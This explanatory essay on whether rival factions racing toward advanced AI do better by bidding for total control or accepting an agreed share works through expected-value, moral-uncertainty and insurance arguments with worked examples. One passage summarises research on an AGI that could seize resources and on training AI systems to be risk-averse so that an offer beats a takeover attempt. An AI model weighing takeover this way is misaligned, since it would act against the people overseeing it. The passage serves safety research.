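# Trying to win or accepting a fair compromise: expected-value and veil-of-ignorance arguments

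## The choice between trying to win and taking an agreed share

A faction is any group, such as a state, company, political movement or religion, that has a view of how the future should go and some chance of gaining the power to bring it about. A faction can make a bid for control, which means trying to win everything and leaves the loser with little or nothing, or it can settle with its rivals for an agreed share, a guaranteed part of future resources or influence. Scholars of war and politics have long asked which choice serves a faction better by its own standards. A small literature on the question has developed since about 2013, because some researchers think that whoever first controls very advanced artificial intelligence could win permanently.

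### Ecologists and welfarists

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) described the choice as a race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists. The deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of wild animals. The animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if it means eliminating most wild habitat. Each side is trying to be the first to control an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities roughly as broad as a person's. The winner can impose its values on every part of the universe reachable from Earth. The two sides have equal resources, so each has a 50% chance of winning.

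Tomasik gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good the outcome is by one faction's standards. Total victory counts as 100 and defeat as 0. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. The race is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 to the ecologists and the same to the welfarists. The pair (50, 50) is the disagreement point, meaning what each side can expect if they reach no bargain. It shifts with the balance of power. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, the race would be worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists, and neither side would gain by signing a deal that gave it less.

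A compromise can be worth more than 50 to both sides because the ecologists do not care equally about every animal. Perhaps they value the diversity of species more than numbers, and large, majestic animals more than termites and cockroaches. The welfarists could offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals but choose the ones the ecologists would miss least, keep some of every kind, and add robot animals or simulations that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as complete victory. If they valued every animal equally, losing 60% of the animals would leave them with only 40, and the deal would just move value from one side to the other.

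These figures are illustrative, and real ecologists might demand more before accepting a compromise. Tomasik mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who is glad to know that there are predators in his woods and would be less satisfied with robot ones. Each faction also has its own scale, on which a score of 60 means 60% of the way from its defeat to its victory. Nothing so far implies that a 60 for the ecologists is as much good as a 60 for the welfarists.

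### The frontier of possible compromises

Picture a graph with the welfarists' utility along the bottom and the ecologists' utility up the side. Victory for the ecologists is the point at the top left, (0, 100), and victory for the welfarists is the point at the bottom right, (100, 0). A straight line between the two shows what the race is worth to each side at every balance of power, with even odds at its midpoint. The best available compromises lie on a curve that joins the same two points but bulges outwards, away from the origin. For illustration, Tomasik gives this curve a formula:

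ecologists' utility = 100 − (welfarists' utility)² / 100

The curve is a frontier, because from any point on it one side can gain only if the other loses. A few of its points, set against the straight line:

| Welfarists' utility | Ecologists' utility under the best compromise | Ecologists' utility from the race |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 96 | 80 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 60 | 64 | 40 |
| 71 | 50 | 29 |
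| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The curve is almost flat near the top left, where raising the welfarists' score from 0 to 20 lowers the ecologists' score by only 4 points, because the first animals lost are the ones ecologists hardly value. It is steep near the bottom right, where raising the welfarists' score from 90 to 100 lowers the ecologists' score by 19. A winner who insists on everything therefore gains rather little over one who leaves something for the other side.

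If the welfarists get 60, the formula gives the ecologists 64, so "60 each" lies just inside the frontier. On the curve itself, the two sides get equal amounts at about 61.8 each. At even odds, both sides do better at any point on the curve between (50, 75) and roughly (71, 50) than they would in the race. The arithmetic so far does not settle which of these points they ought to choose, because that is a question about bargaining and fairness. The two factions and this curve serve as the running example from here on.

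Tomasik expects the curve to bulge whenever two factions' values are not complete opposites. If the ecologists valued exactly what the welfarists hated, and in the same proportions, the curve would flatten into the straight line, and no deal could be better for both factions than trying to win.

### How value grows with resources

The bulge can also come from the way a faction's value grows as it gets more resources, and here three shapes matter.

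Value is linear when it grows in proportion to resources. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. If the staple faction has a one-in-three chance of winning everything, it values that gamble exactly as much as a guaranteed third of the resources, at least when the contest uses up no resources and both sides use the same materials equally well.

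Value is concave in resources when each further unit adds less than the one before. Fin Moorhouse gives an example in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. One of two parties will end up with 100 units and the other with 25, and each is equally likely to get the larger share. If value is the square root of resources, the gamble is worth the average of 10 and 5, or 7.5. If the parties agree beforehand to split the total equally, each gets 62.5 units for certain, worth about 7.91. The gamble's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a party would find exactly as good, is 7.5², or 56.25 units. Each party would therefore give up as many as 6.25 of its 62.5 expected units to avoid the risk.

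Value is convex when it grows faster than resources. Tomasik gives the example of an agent who believes that the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. A brain made from all the matter M in the reachable universe would then be worth M², and one made from half of it would be worth M²/4. A 50% chance of getting all the matter has an expected value of M²/2, twice the value of a guaranteed half, so this agent would gamble. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but advises caution about the possibility.

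In his example, both the ecologists and the welfarists have concave value, because each can satisfy its most important concerns first. The utilities of 0, 50 and 100 already include this. A faction's dislike of risk shows up in how few resources it needs to reach a utility of 50, so marking down the 50 from the race for risk would wrongly count that dislike twice.

### Where the question came from

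Tomasik's basic observation is older than the worry about AI. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in "Rationalist explanations for war" that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated settlement to a fight, with the terms set roughly by each side's chance of winning. He also quotes a 2008 proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord. Charities on opposite sides of the gun-control and abortion debates spend money to undo each other's work, and Ord suggested that they cut this spending by equal amounts and give the savings to a cause both support.

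Tomasik acknowledges that his essay draws heavily on Carl Shulman. Shulman's conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, considers a dispute between people and a machine. An AGI with almost any goal has a use for resources, and a powerful enough one could seize them. Shulman focused on the case where the machine is unsure whether it would succeed. He argued that, with a narrow class of exceptions, very different goals all lead to value that is concave in resources, and that an AGI with such value would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it was very likely to win. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* has since applied this argument, advising companies to train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that a fairly small offer can be more attractive to them than a risky attempt at takeover.

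Tomasik extended the argument from machines to ideologies and stressed that it does not depend on goodwill. A faction can have strong reasons to compromise even if it gives the other side's aims no moral weight, or even fears them.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse resist the conclusion that you lose nearly everything unless you take control yourself. That conclusion can seem to follow if only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, which is their starting premise, and if other people will not come to share your values. They doubt that most people will come to agree on the correct values and act on them. They think the most likely route to a very good future is for a smaller number of people to do so, and then to trade and bargain with everyone else. They are much less hopeful if the rival views are all linear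 in resources and each has its own highly particular idea of the best use for them.

In a 2026 essay, Moorhouse argues that some good bargains exist only while the outcome is unknown. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but only before lightning strikes. Moorhouse raises this as an objection to the view, held by many people, that society should put off lasting commitments until it has had time to learn and reflect. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* similarly recommends delaying events that could force civilisation onto a single path.

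### Why AI makes the stakes look permanent

In most political contests the loser can try again, as a party can at the next election, and a state that breaks its word must expect its neighbours to remember. Tomasik notes that such repeated dealings give even selfish parties strong reasons to cooperate, whereas a race to build the first AGI amounts to a single round. He adds, however, that the race has many intermediate steps at which the parties can still reward or punish one another.

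The single round matters because it could end in a decisive strategic advantage, which the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). Earlier conquerors lost their gains when their heirs quarrelled or their subjects rebelled, but AI might remove some of those limits. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that people who hold power through AI would probably also use it to entrench themselves, so any harm they did could last very long. In Moorhouse's scenario without early agreements, one great power eventually pulls ahead, by which time it is too late to negotiate, and the losers end up with nothing.

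Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, is "not a given", and that some AI researchers are sceptical. Tomasik doubts that a settlement made at the start would hold forever, because the agents who carry it out would have to keep their goals for billions of years, and he thinks that very hard to achieve in systems that learn and change. His doubt applies equally to a victor's regime. Still, even a modest probability of a permanent result makes the choice important, since a faction that loses such a contest cannot make up the loss later.

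### Three uncertainties

People discussing this choice often confuse three kinds of doubt: whether one would win, whether one's values are correct, and which party one is. These doubts support different arguments, and a faction can have any one of them without the others.

The only uncertainty in Tomasik's race is about who will win. That depends on power, so moral confidence does not reduce the uncertainty. Welfarists who are completely sure they are right still expect 50 from the race and 60 from the deal. A lead in the race does reduce the uncertainty, so arguments that rest on it weaken as one side grows stronger.

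Correct values are the values by which people ought to judge outcomes or, for those who deny that there are moral facts, the values one would hold after full reflection. Suppose the ecologists are certain to win but think their own values and the welfarists' are equally likely to be correct. If they impose their plan, they have an even chance of achieving 100 by the correct standard and an even chance of achieving 0, so the expected value is 50. The compromise yields 60 whichever side is right. These are the same numbers as in the race, which makes it easy to confuse uncertainty about whose values are correct with uncertainty about who will win. The moral version also requires assuming that a point on the ecologists' scale matters as much as a point on the welfarists'.

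Few people doubt which party they are, so philosophers introduce that doubt on purpose through a veil of ignorance, a device for choosing fairly in which the chooser does not know which party they will turn out to be. John Harsanyi and John Rawls both used one and reached different principles. A veil removes the influence of power, which doubt about winning cannot do. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of victory and know who they are, they expect 80 from the race and will turn down a deal worth 60. A chooser who is equally likely to be either party and goes by the average expects 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 from the race, the same as at even odds, and still prefers the 60.

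Moorhouse compares early agreements about AI to a choice behind a veil of ignorance, since rivals who cannot tell who will win have some reason to favour terms that the loser could tolerate. He calls the analogy imperfect because the veil is only partial. The United States and China know which country they are, what they want and roughly how strong they are, and they learn more with each month of the race.

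## Comparing the expected value of a bid for control and of a share

A faction deciding whether to bid for control is usually unsure both whether it would win and whether its values are right. A single formula can account for both uncertainties, and in the simplest case, the faction's uncertainty about its values favours neither a bid nor a share.

### The general formula

Suppose we measure every outcome by the correct values, whatever those turn out to be, and count a future that devotes all its resources to them as 1. The comparison then needs four quantities:

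- c_i is the credence, or probability, that faction i holds the correct values.
- w_i is faction i's chance of winning a contest for control.
- s_i is the agreed share that faction i would get under a compromise.
- d is the fraction of value that the conflict destroys.

The factions' chances of winning add up to 1, because one of them wins, and their shares also add up to 1. The credences can add up to less than 1, because all the factions might be wrong. We assume for now that value is linear in resources and that resources held by a faction with mistaken values are worth nothing.

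If the factions fight, a victory for faction i is worth 1 − d if its values are correct and 0 if they are not. Provided that being right neither helps nor hurts a faction in the contest, the probability that faction i is both right and victorious is c_i × w_i. Adding up over all the factions, which the symbol Σ stands for, gives:

expected value of fighting = (1 − d) × Σ c_i w_i

Under a compromise, faction i gets s_i for certain and puts it to good use with probability c_i:

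expected value of compromise = Σ c_i s_i

Take two factions, A and B, that are equally strong and could agree on half each. Conflict would destroy a fifth of the value, so d = 0.2. Exactly one of them is right, and the credence in A's values is 0.7. Fighting is then worth 0.8 × (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40, and compromise is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. Other credences give the same totals:

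| Credence in A's values | Fighting: A's victory + B's victory | Compromise: A's half + B's half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40 | 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 + 0.00 = 0.40 | 0.50 + 0.00 = 0.50 |

As confidence in A rises, more of the value comes from A's victory or A's half, but the advantage of compromise stays at 0.10.

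### Why credence cancels

According to a popular argument for compromise, a faction's bid for control has value only if the faction is right and wins, whereas a share is guaranteed. A faction with an even chance of being right and an even chance of winning would then compare 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with a guaranteed 0.5, so compromise looks twice as good even if conflict destroys nothing.

The argument discounts the bid for the chance that the faction is mistaken, but not the share. The deal guarantees a faction half the resources, but if its values are mistaken, it wastes that half just as it would have wasted the whole. Its half is therefore also worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In general, a faction's own part of the comparison is (1 − d) × c_i × w_i for the bid and c_i × s_i for the share. Its credence in itself, c_i, multiplies both and cancels, so this part of the comparison depends only on whether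 s_i is larger than (1 − d) × w_i.

When every faction is counted and each one's share equals its chance of winning, the two sums are identical. Fighting is then worth 1 − d times as much as compromise, whatever anyone believes about ethics. If d is zero, the two options are worth the same, as they were for Tomasik's paperclip and staple factions, which had no moral doubts.

In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought comes close to the popular argument when it claims that the United States should much prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. If value is linear in resources, the two options have the same expected value. The claim is still plausible as a point about national self-interest, but only because a country's wants are probably concave in resources.

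Shares need not match the odds, and the general difference between the two options has two parts:

compromise − fighting = Σ c_i (s_i − w_i) + d × Σ c_i w_i

The sum on the left is positive if the deal gives more to the likelier views than the contest would on average. The sum on the right is the value that the factions save by not fighting. If A and B are equally credible, the sum on the left is zero however they divide the resources. Credence affects the result if A trusts its own values far more than B's, because A will then count a share smaller than its chance of winning as a real loss.

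Moral uncertainty alone gives no reason to divide resources. Suppose a trustee controls all the resources and has a credence of 0.7 in A's values and 0.3 in B's. Dividing the resources in those proportions has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while giving everything to A has an expected value of 0.70. Many people still feel that a division is right. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss donors who spread their gifts across charities in proportion to their credence in the moral theories that recommend them. They find this intuitively attractive and note that philanthropists distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, yet no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it.

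The formula also assumes that being right does not help a faction win. If instead A and B are equally credible and whichever is right has a 60% chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, slightly less than the 0.50 from compromise. If that chance were above 62.5%, fighting would be worth more than compromise.

One reason to expect such a link is that people who care about others far in the future tend to save more, so their share of the world's wealth may grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their essay for Forethought, give this argument some weight but reply that a person can be patient and morally motivated yet completely misguided. They also warn against treating past victories as evidence of moral truth. If Germany had won the Second World War, prevailing values might now be much more authoritarian, and people brought up with them would presumably approve of them, so winning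 a contest for control seems to be poor evidence of being right.

### When a rival's victory is worth something

So far a future run on mistaken values has been worth nothing. Real factions usually share some aims, so let m be the worth of a rival's victory by one's own values, on a scale where one's own victory is worth 1. Using the same m for every mistaken view, the formulas become:

fighting = (1 − d) × [m + (1 − m) × Σ c_i w_i]

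compromise = m + (1 − m) × Σ c_i s_i

If m is 0.4 in the example of A and B, compromise is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 and fighting is worth 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56. Both figures are higher than before, but fighting is still worth four-fifths as much as compromise. When shares equal the odds, m cannot change which option is better. But with a higher m, a faction has less to gain from winning and more to lose from destruction. A conflict that destroys a fifth of the total now reduces expected value by 0.14 instead of 0.10. A faction that shares many aims with its rival can therefore more easily accept an offer below its odds.

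Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014) gives an example in which the two sides' values overlap very heavily. Two superpowers with equal chances compete to build the first strong AI, and one cares slightly more than the other about reducing suffering. The future would contain an amount of suffering X if the side that cares more won and 1.02X if the other did, for an average of 1.01X. A compromise is assumed to lower this to 1.009X, a reduction of about 0.1%. The gain depends on assuming diminishing returns, meaning that the easiest reductions in suffering come first. With linear returns, an equal compromise would also lead to 1.01X.

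The size of m is hard to estimate. Almost any faction will want knowledge and feats of engineering, if only as means to other ends, and both may also be good in themselves. In the same Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this is enough for a very good future. Someone who wants as many books as possible will end up with far more than someone who just finds it useful to be well-read.

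They also expect present agreement to weaken as technology improves. People who value pleasure and people who value the satisfaction of preferences both favour better health today. With much more control over minds, the first group might aim for undifferentiated bliss with few preferences, which the second group would consider a poor life. So m may be high between two political parties now but low between their distant successors.

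m can also be negative. Suppose a rival would fill the universe with suffering, and its victory counts as −2. With equal credence and equal odds, the expected result is −0.5. Under the formula, destroying a fifth of everything then counts as an improvement, because it leaves less of a bad future. A single fraction d therefore makes sense only when the expected outcome is good. A faction with such a rival has to consider separately which good and bad things a conflict would remove and which it would add.

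MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, use numbers to answer the worry that you lose nearly everything unless you take control yourself. Suppose you have a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you had all of it. Becoming a hundred times as powerful might raise that to a millionth. In a world where people, and perhaps other beings, would largely converge on the same values after reflection, you could do better by raising civilisation's chance of survival by more than one part in 100,000. They think a career devoted to the problem could achieve this, so they give such worlds more weight when deciding what to do. Their calculation is about individuals who start with very little power and does not apply to a state with an even chance of winning everything.

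### When moral uncertainty does favour compromise

In his Forethought essay on early agreements, Moorhouse thinks that a morally uncertain person should probably prefer a morally diverse future to staking everything on one value system, because different value systems can trade with each other. This fits the arithmetic above, in which spreading resources across views makes the result less variable but no better on average. Moral doubt can therefore favour a compromise only if something else also changes, such as the views being able to trade.

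The correct view may need only a modest share of resources, which would make value sharply concave in the share it gets. Suppose a tenth of all resources would completely satisfy A's values, and a tenth would completely satisfy B's. If each gets half, the future is as good as it could be whichever of them is right, so compromise is worth 1, while fighting is still worth 0.40.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* develops the idea in a model with three kinds of powerholder, meaning a person who controls part of the future. "Bodhisattvas" hold the correct values and want to devote vast resources to them. "Rivals" want just as much for an incompatible purpose. "Easygoers" care mostly about our own galaxy. When the distant galaxies come up for auction, the easygoers hardly bid, so the bodhisattvas and rivals divide them.

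If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a single ruler chosen at random has a one in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva. The expected fraction of achievable value rises to about 9% with 1,000 powerholders, about 43% with 10,000, and almost 50% with 100,000. After that it stays at p/(p + q), where p is the rate of bodhisattvas and q the rate of rivals, and adding people only makes the outcome more predictable.

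This plateau has the same explanation as the cancelling of credence. In a population made up equally of bodhisattvas and rivals, a single ruler would already give an expected value of 50%, and sharing power would add nothing. The whole gain from sharing comes from the easygoers, who leave most of the universe to people who want it more. Easygoers may become rarer, since according to Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, many groups might start to value resources linearly once they have satisfied their more modest wants.

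### The option value of keeping several views alive

The other possibility is that people learn more about ethics later and act on it. A choice has option value if it lets them do this. Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates option value with two kinds of charitable work. Short-term work is certain to be worth 1. Long-term work has one chance in N of being worth N and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is also 1. But if people who begin with long-term work find out halfway that short-term work is better, they can switch and still get half its value. This option raises the expected value of starting with long-term work to about 1.5 when N is large.

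To apply this to A and B, let r be the chance that a faction with mistaken values eventually gives them up and uses its resources as the correct values require. Under the compromise, half the resources are used correctly from the beginning and the other half come to be used correctly with probability r, so the expected value is 0.5 + 0.5r. If r is 0.3, the expected value is 0.65.

But a sole winner could also go on reflecting. If it has the same chance of correcting its mistakes, victory is also worth 0.65 before accounting for losses from the conflict. In the formula, r works the same way as m, and an equal r on both sides doesn't change the ranking. Preserving several views has an option-value advantage over a single victory only if factions that share power are more likely to correct their mistakes, or if resources can move to the better view without anyone changing their mind. If the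 winner's chance of correcting its mistakes were only 0.1, for example, victory would be worth 0.55 before losses from the conflict and 0.44 after them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of draft readers of their Forethought essay thought even a global dictator might well work out what is truly valuable and pursue it. MacAskill and Moorhouse are much less hopeful. Superintelligent advisers could greatly improve a ruler's ability to reflect, but politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether those aims are wrong. Even a ruler who heard the right argument might not act on it, just as you might buy your partner a birthday present despite suspecting that, after countless years of ethical reflection, you could no longer justify the expense.

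These doubts apply to every faction, including those that share power, but a sole winner also lacks equals who disagree. Forethought's article on moral diversity suggests that a dictator could end up surrounded by yes-men who depend on them completely, whereas powerholders with different ideologies can challenge one another. According to the article, most of this benefit would probably come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred. Powerholders with rare values could also use their own AI systems to develop the best case for those values. People without power might not have the means to do so, or the powerful might not take them seriously.

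The benefit disappears if powerholders retreat into separate circles of friends and flattering AIs. A single ruler could also, in principle, be what the article calls a superreflector, someone who orders AI systems to make the best case for every known value system and to invent millions of new ones. By the article's guess, between one in ten and one in 10,000 powerholders would do this. A faction planning a bid for control may believe it would be one of them, but it is asking everyone else to trust that belief, and nobody could correct it if it later decided not to reflect.

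Bargains can also move resources without changing anyone's values. Moorhouse's Forethought essay describes Ava and Ben, who each have 50 units of resources. There is a 10% chance that a view on which each unit can do 100 times as much good turns out to be correct. Ava cares about this and Ben does not. Ben therefore promises Ava all 50 of his units if that view proves correct, which would give her all 100, and she promises him 6 of hers if it does not. Her expected moral impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and his expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4. These gains depend on having someone to trade with, so a sole winner could not get them.

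Such a deal needs a judge whose verdict both sides will accept, but moral questions rarely get settled that firmly. Moorhouse suggests that the parties could agree in advance on an AI model as the judge, tests of its fairness and the exact question to put to it. That would be hard for factions in a struggle for control, though it may be realistic for individuals.

Sharing power is also risky, because each additional powerholder might be willing to ruin the future for everyone. When Forethought adds such "destroyers" to its model, at a guessed rate of between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, expected value rises until there are about 10,000 powerholders, then falls. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage. Even if someone could, this would only be an argument against having a very large number of independent powers, and wouldn't support having just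 one.

The terms of the compromise matter too, because a permanent division would also prevent people from acting on what they learn. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. The members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later.

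Moorhouse, in his essay for Forethought, points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. He also sees a drawback in time limits. Whichever side is stronger at the time of the review can demand better terms, so both sides have a reason to race for the stronger position as the date approaches.

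## Gains from compromise through insurance and trade

A bid for control and a compromise have the same expected value if value is linear, each faction's share under the compromise matches its odds of winning, and fighting destroys nothing. Even if fighting destroys nothing, compromise can be better when the factions have concave value or want different things. The gain resembles insurance in the first case and ordinary trade in the second.

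### A sure half or an even chance of everything

If a faction's utility is the square root of its share of the resources, a guaranteed half gives it a utility of √0.5, or about 0.71. An even chance of getting everything or nothing gives it an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50, the same as a guaranteed quarter. Two such factions could therefore throw away almost half the resources, divide the rest equally and still be better off than in an even, winner-take-all contest that used up no resources.

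By Jensen's inequality, when value is concave, the value of the average amount is greater than the average of the values. A faction therefore prefers a guaranteed amount to any gamble that yields the same amount on average. In his essay for Forethought, Moorhouse uses this to show that risk-averse parties can always gain by pooling their risks, unless those risks are perfectly correlated. People do this when they pay into a common fund that helps whoever falls ill. Rivals for control are ideally suited to pooling risks because one side loses exactly when the other wins.

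Tomasik gives the extreme case of an egoist whose only goal is to have one immortal copy of herself. Her chance of winning the whole universe is negligible, but a compromise could give her everything she wants while taking almost nothing from anyone else. The value of the deal to her is roughly the probability that it goes through.

### A deal between the United States and China

In Moorhouse's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today, and one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, which makes victory worth 4 and defeat worth 0. Going from 10 units to 100 is therefore worth as much to either country as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

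If p is the chance that the United States wins, the contest is worth 4p to the United States and 4(1 − p) to China. Converting these utilities back into resources gives the certainty equivalents:

United States: 10^(4p) units

China: 10^(4(1 − p)) units

At even odds, the contest is worth 2 to each side, the same as 100 guaranteed units. An equal division would give each side 5,000 units. Moorhouse defines the surplus from a deal as the 10,000 units minus the two certainty equivalents, which is the most the two sides together would give up to avoid the contest.

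| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

An equal division suits both sides as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, a deal is still possible at almost any odds short of certainty, but the terms become very lopsided. With a 99% chance of winning, the United States would demand at least 91% of everything.

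At even odds, each side would prefer any share above 1% to fighting. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to agree in this model, but it barely narrows down which split they should choose.

### Why the gain shrinks with delay

As the contest goes on, both sides learn more about who is likely to win. Neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because it would already have adjusted its estimate. But a shift away from even odds reduces the surplus from compromise more than an equal shift back toward even odds increases it, so the surplus shrinks on average as the sides learn more.

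Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and next year's news will change that to either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus is about 8,409 units now. It would rise to 9,353 at 70% and fall to 6,016 at 90%, for an average of 7,685. Waiting would reduce the two sides' expected surplus by 724 units, even though the expected chance of an American win stays at 80%.

Moorhouse finds that if the two sides always divide the surplus equally, the leader has a reason to delay signing and the weaker side has a reason to sign quickly. In the example, signing now would give the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. Signing next year would give the United States either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values at about 6,091 guaranteed units. China would get either 4,692 or 3,011, which it values at about 3,759.

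China can overcome the American reluctance by offering better terms now. If the two sides sign today for the average of what they expect next year, the United States gets 6,148 units and China gets 3,852. Both prefer this to waiting, because waiting makes the agreed share uncertain. This requires the two sides to agree about the odds and to trust that the deal will still be enforced after one of them pulls ahead.

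### The objection to early deals

An early deal also binds people before they have had time to think, which Moorhouse regards as the main objection to his proposal. He is concerned about people who later realise that the deal was a mistake even given what they knew when they signed it, rather than those who regret buying insurance only because nothing went wrong, a risk every buyer knows about. Someone might sell a claim to distant stars because they can't imagine wanting so much, then discover moral or personal aims that would have used it. If AI has made human labour nearly worthless by then, they cannot earn the loss back.

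He cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, but most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small group of insiders became extremely wealthy. Early deals about space could have the same result if only rich and well-connected people understood what the claims were worth.

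Moorhouse suggests several safeguards. Only people who could show they understood the stakes would be allowed to make such deals. Society could also cap the share of their future resources that people may commit, at 10% for example, so that even a terrible decision would leave them with the rest. And the parties could agree to cancel a deal if a future AI model they had chosen together judged it ill-conceived from the start. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, but not for poor judgement alone, so such a clause would go much further.

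Moorhouse proposes the cap mainly for individuals, but it would also work surprisingly well between the two powers. If they agree only that the winner will give the loser a tenth of the 10,000 units, then at even odds each side has an equal chance of getting 9,000 or about 1,000 units. That gamble is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 for the contest without a transfer and 5,000 for an equal division. On the logarithmic scale, the agreement provides about 87% of the benefit of an equal division.

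Voiding clauses seem less suitable for great powers. By the time anyone invoked one, the winner would know it had won, and would have a strong incentive to present its regret as the discovery of an earlier mistake. Moorhouse also notes that regret and mistakes are hard to tell apart, and thinks AI could help judges do so. He doesn't think any of his safeguards is foolproof, and would permit the most promising kinds of deal gradually.

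He is most enthusiastic about deals between great powers, and the objection does seem weaker there than for individuals. A power that refuses to share may lose everything, including the chance to act on anything it later learns, whereas a citizen who refuses to sell a voucher still has it.

### How much depends on the shape of value

Moorhouse's figures depend heavily on his choice of a logarithm and on how little he leaves the loser. The table below compares his version with one that replaces the logarithm with a square root and one that keeps the logarithm but leaves the loser 1,000 units and the winner 9,000.

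| | Logarithm, loser keeps 1 | Square root, loser keeps 1 | Logarithm, loser keeps 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus at 50:50 | 98% | 49% | 40% |
| Surplus at 90:10 | 60% | 18% | 15% |
| Surplus at 99:1 | 8.8% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| American chances at which an equal division suits both | 8% to 92% | 30% to 70% | 27% to 73% |

The surplus is much smaller, but it stays positive and still shrinks as the odds become more uneven. With linear value it would disappear. If the loser kept nothing, logarithmic utility would make defeat infinitely bad, and each side would accept any share, however small, to avoid the slightest chance of defeat. No real government behaves like that, so the 98% figure is better read as an illustration than as an estimate.

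Compromise insures a faction against defeat, and insurance is more valuable when the potential loss is severe. A faction that expects its rival to be generous in victory therefore has less to gain from a deal than one that expects to lose everything.

For the same reason, very rich factions may behave as if value were linear in resources. Suppose that 1% of all resources would satisfy a faction's ordinary wants, such as safety, comfort and the survival of its culture, and that satisfying them is worth 90 points out of 100. The other 99% would go to a project that can use any amount of matter, and would add up to 10 points in proportion to the amount used. If defeat means getting nothing, an even chance of everything is worth 50 points and a guaranteed half is worth about 95. But if the loser will keep 1% in any case, both options are worth about 95 and the insurance has no value, because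 the faction is only contesting the last 10 points, which are linear in resources.

A deal can work even if only one side is risk-averse. Tomasik notes that insurance benefits both parties simply because a loss of a few thousand dollars matters much less to the company than to its customer. If one power in Moorhouse's model had linear value and the other still had logarithmic value, then at even odds the first would need about 5,000 units to accept a deal and the second only 100, leaving a surplus of 49%. The linear power could also demand nearly everything, because its rival would accept almost any offer.

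The same difference also makes trade possible when no one knows how large the total will be. In another of Moorhouse's examples, Annie's value is linear in the units she owns, and Bob's is logarithmic. Each will own 100 units if the economy expands into space and 10 if it does not, with equal probability. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the expansion happens, and she promises him 8 if it doesn't. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob's average falls from 55 to 44, but he still prefers the deal because his certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 units to 35.5.

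### Disliking risk in value itself

So far the factions have turned down gambles only because extra resources are worth less and less to them. A person might also dislike risk in value itself. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends this attitude as rational in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her risk-weighted theory, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvement that the better outcome would bring, multiplied by a weight r(p) that depends on its probability p:

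risk-weighted value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

Someone who maximises expected value weights a possible gain by its probability. A cautious person might weight it by the square of the probability, so that a 50% chance counts for only 0.25. For cautious ecologists, the race against the welfarists at even odds would be worth 25 instead of 50. They would accept the deal worth 60 until their chance of winning reached about 77%, whereas ecologists who maximise expected value would refuse it once their chance passed 60%.

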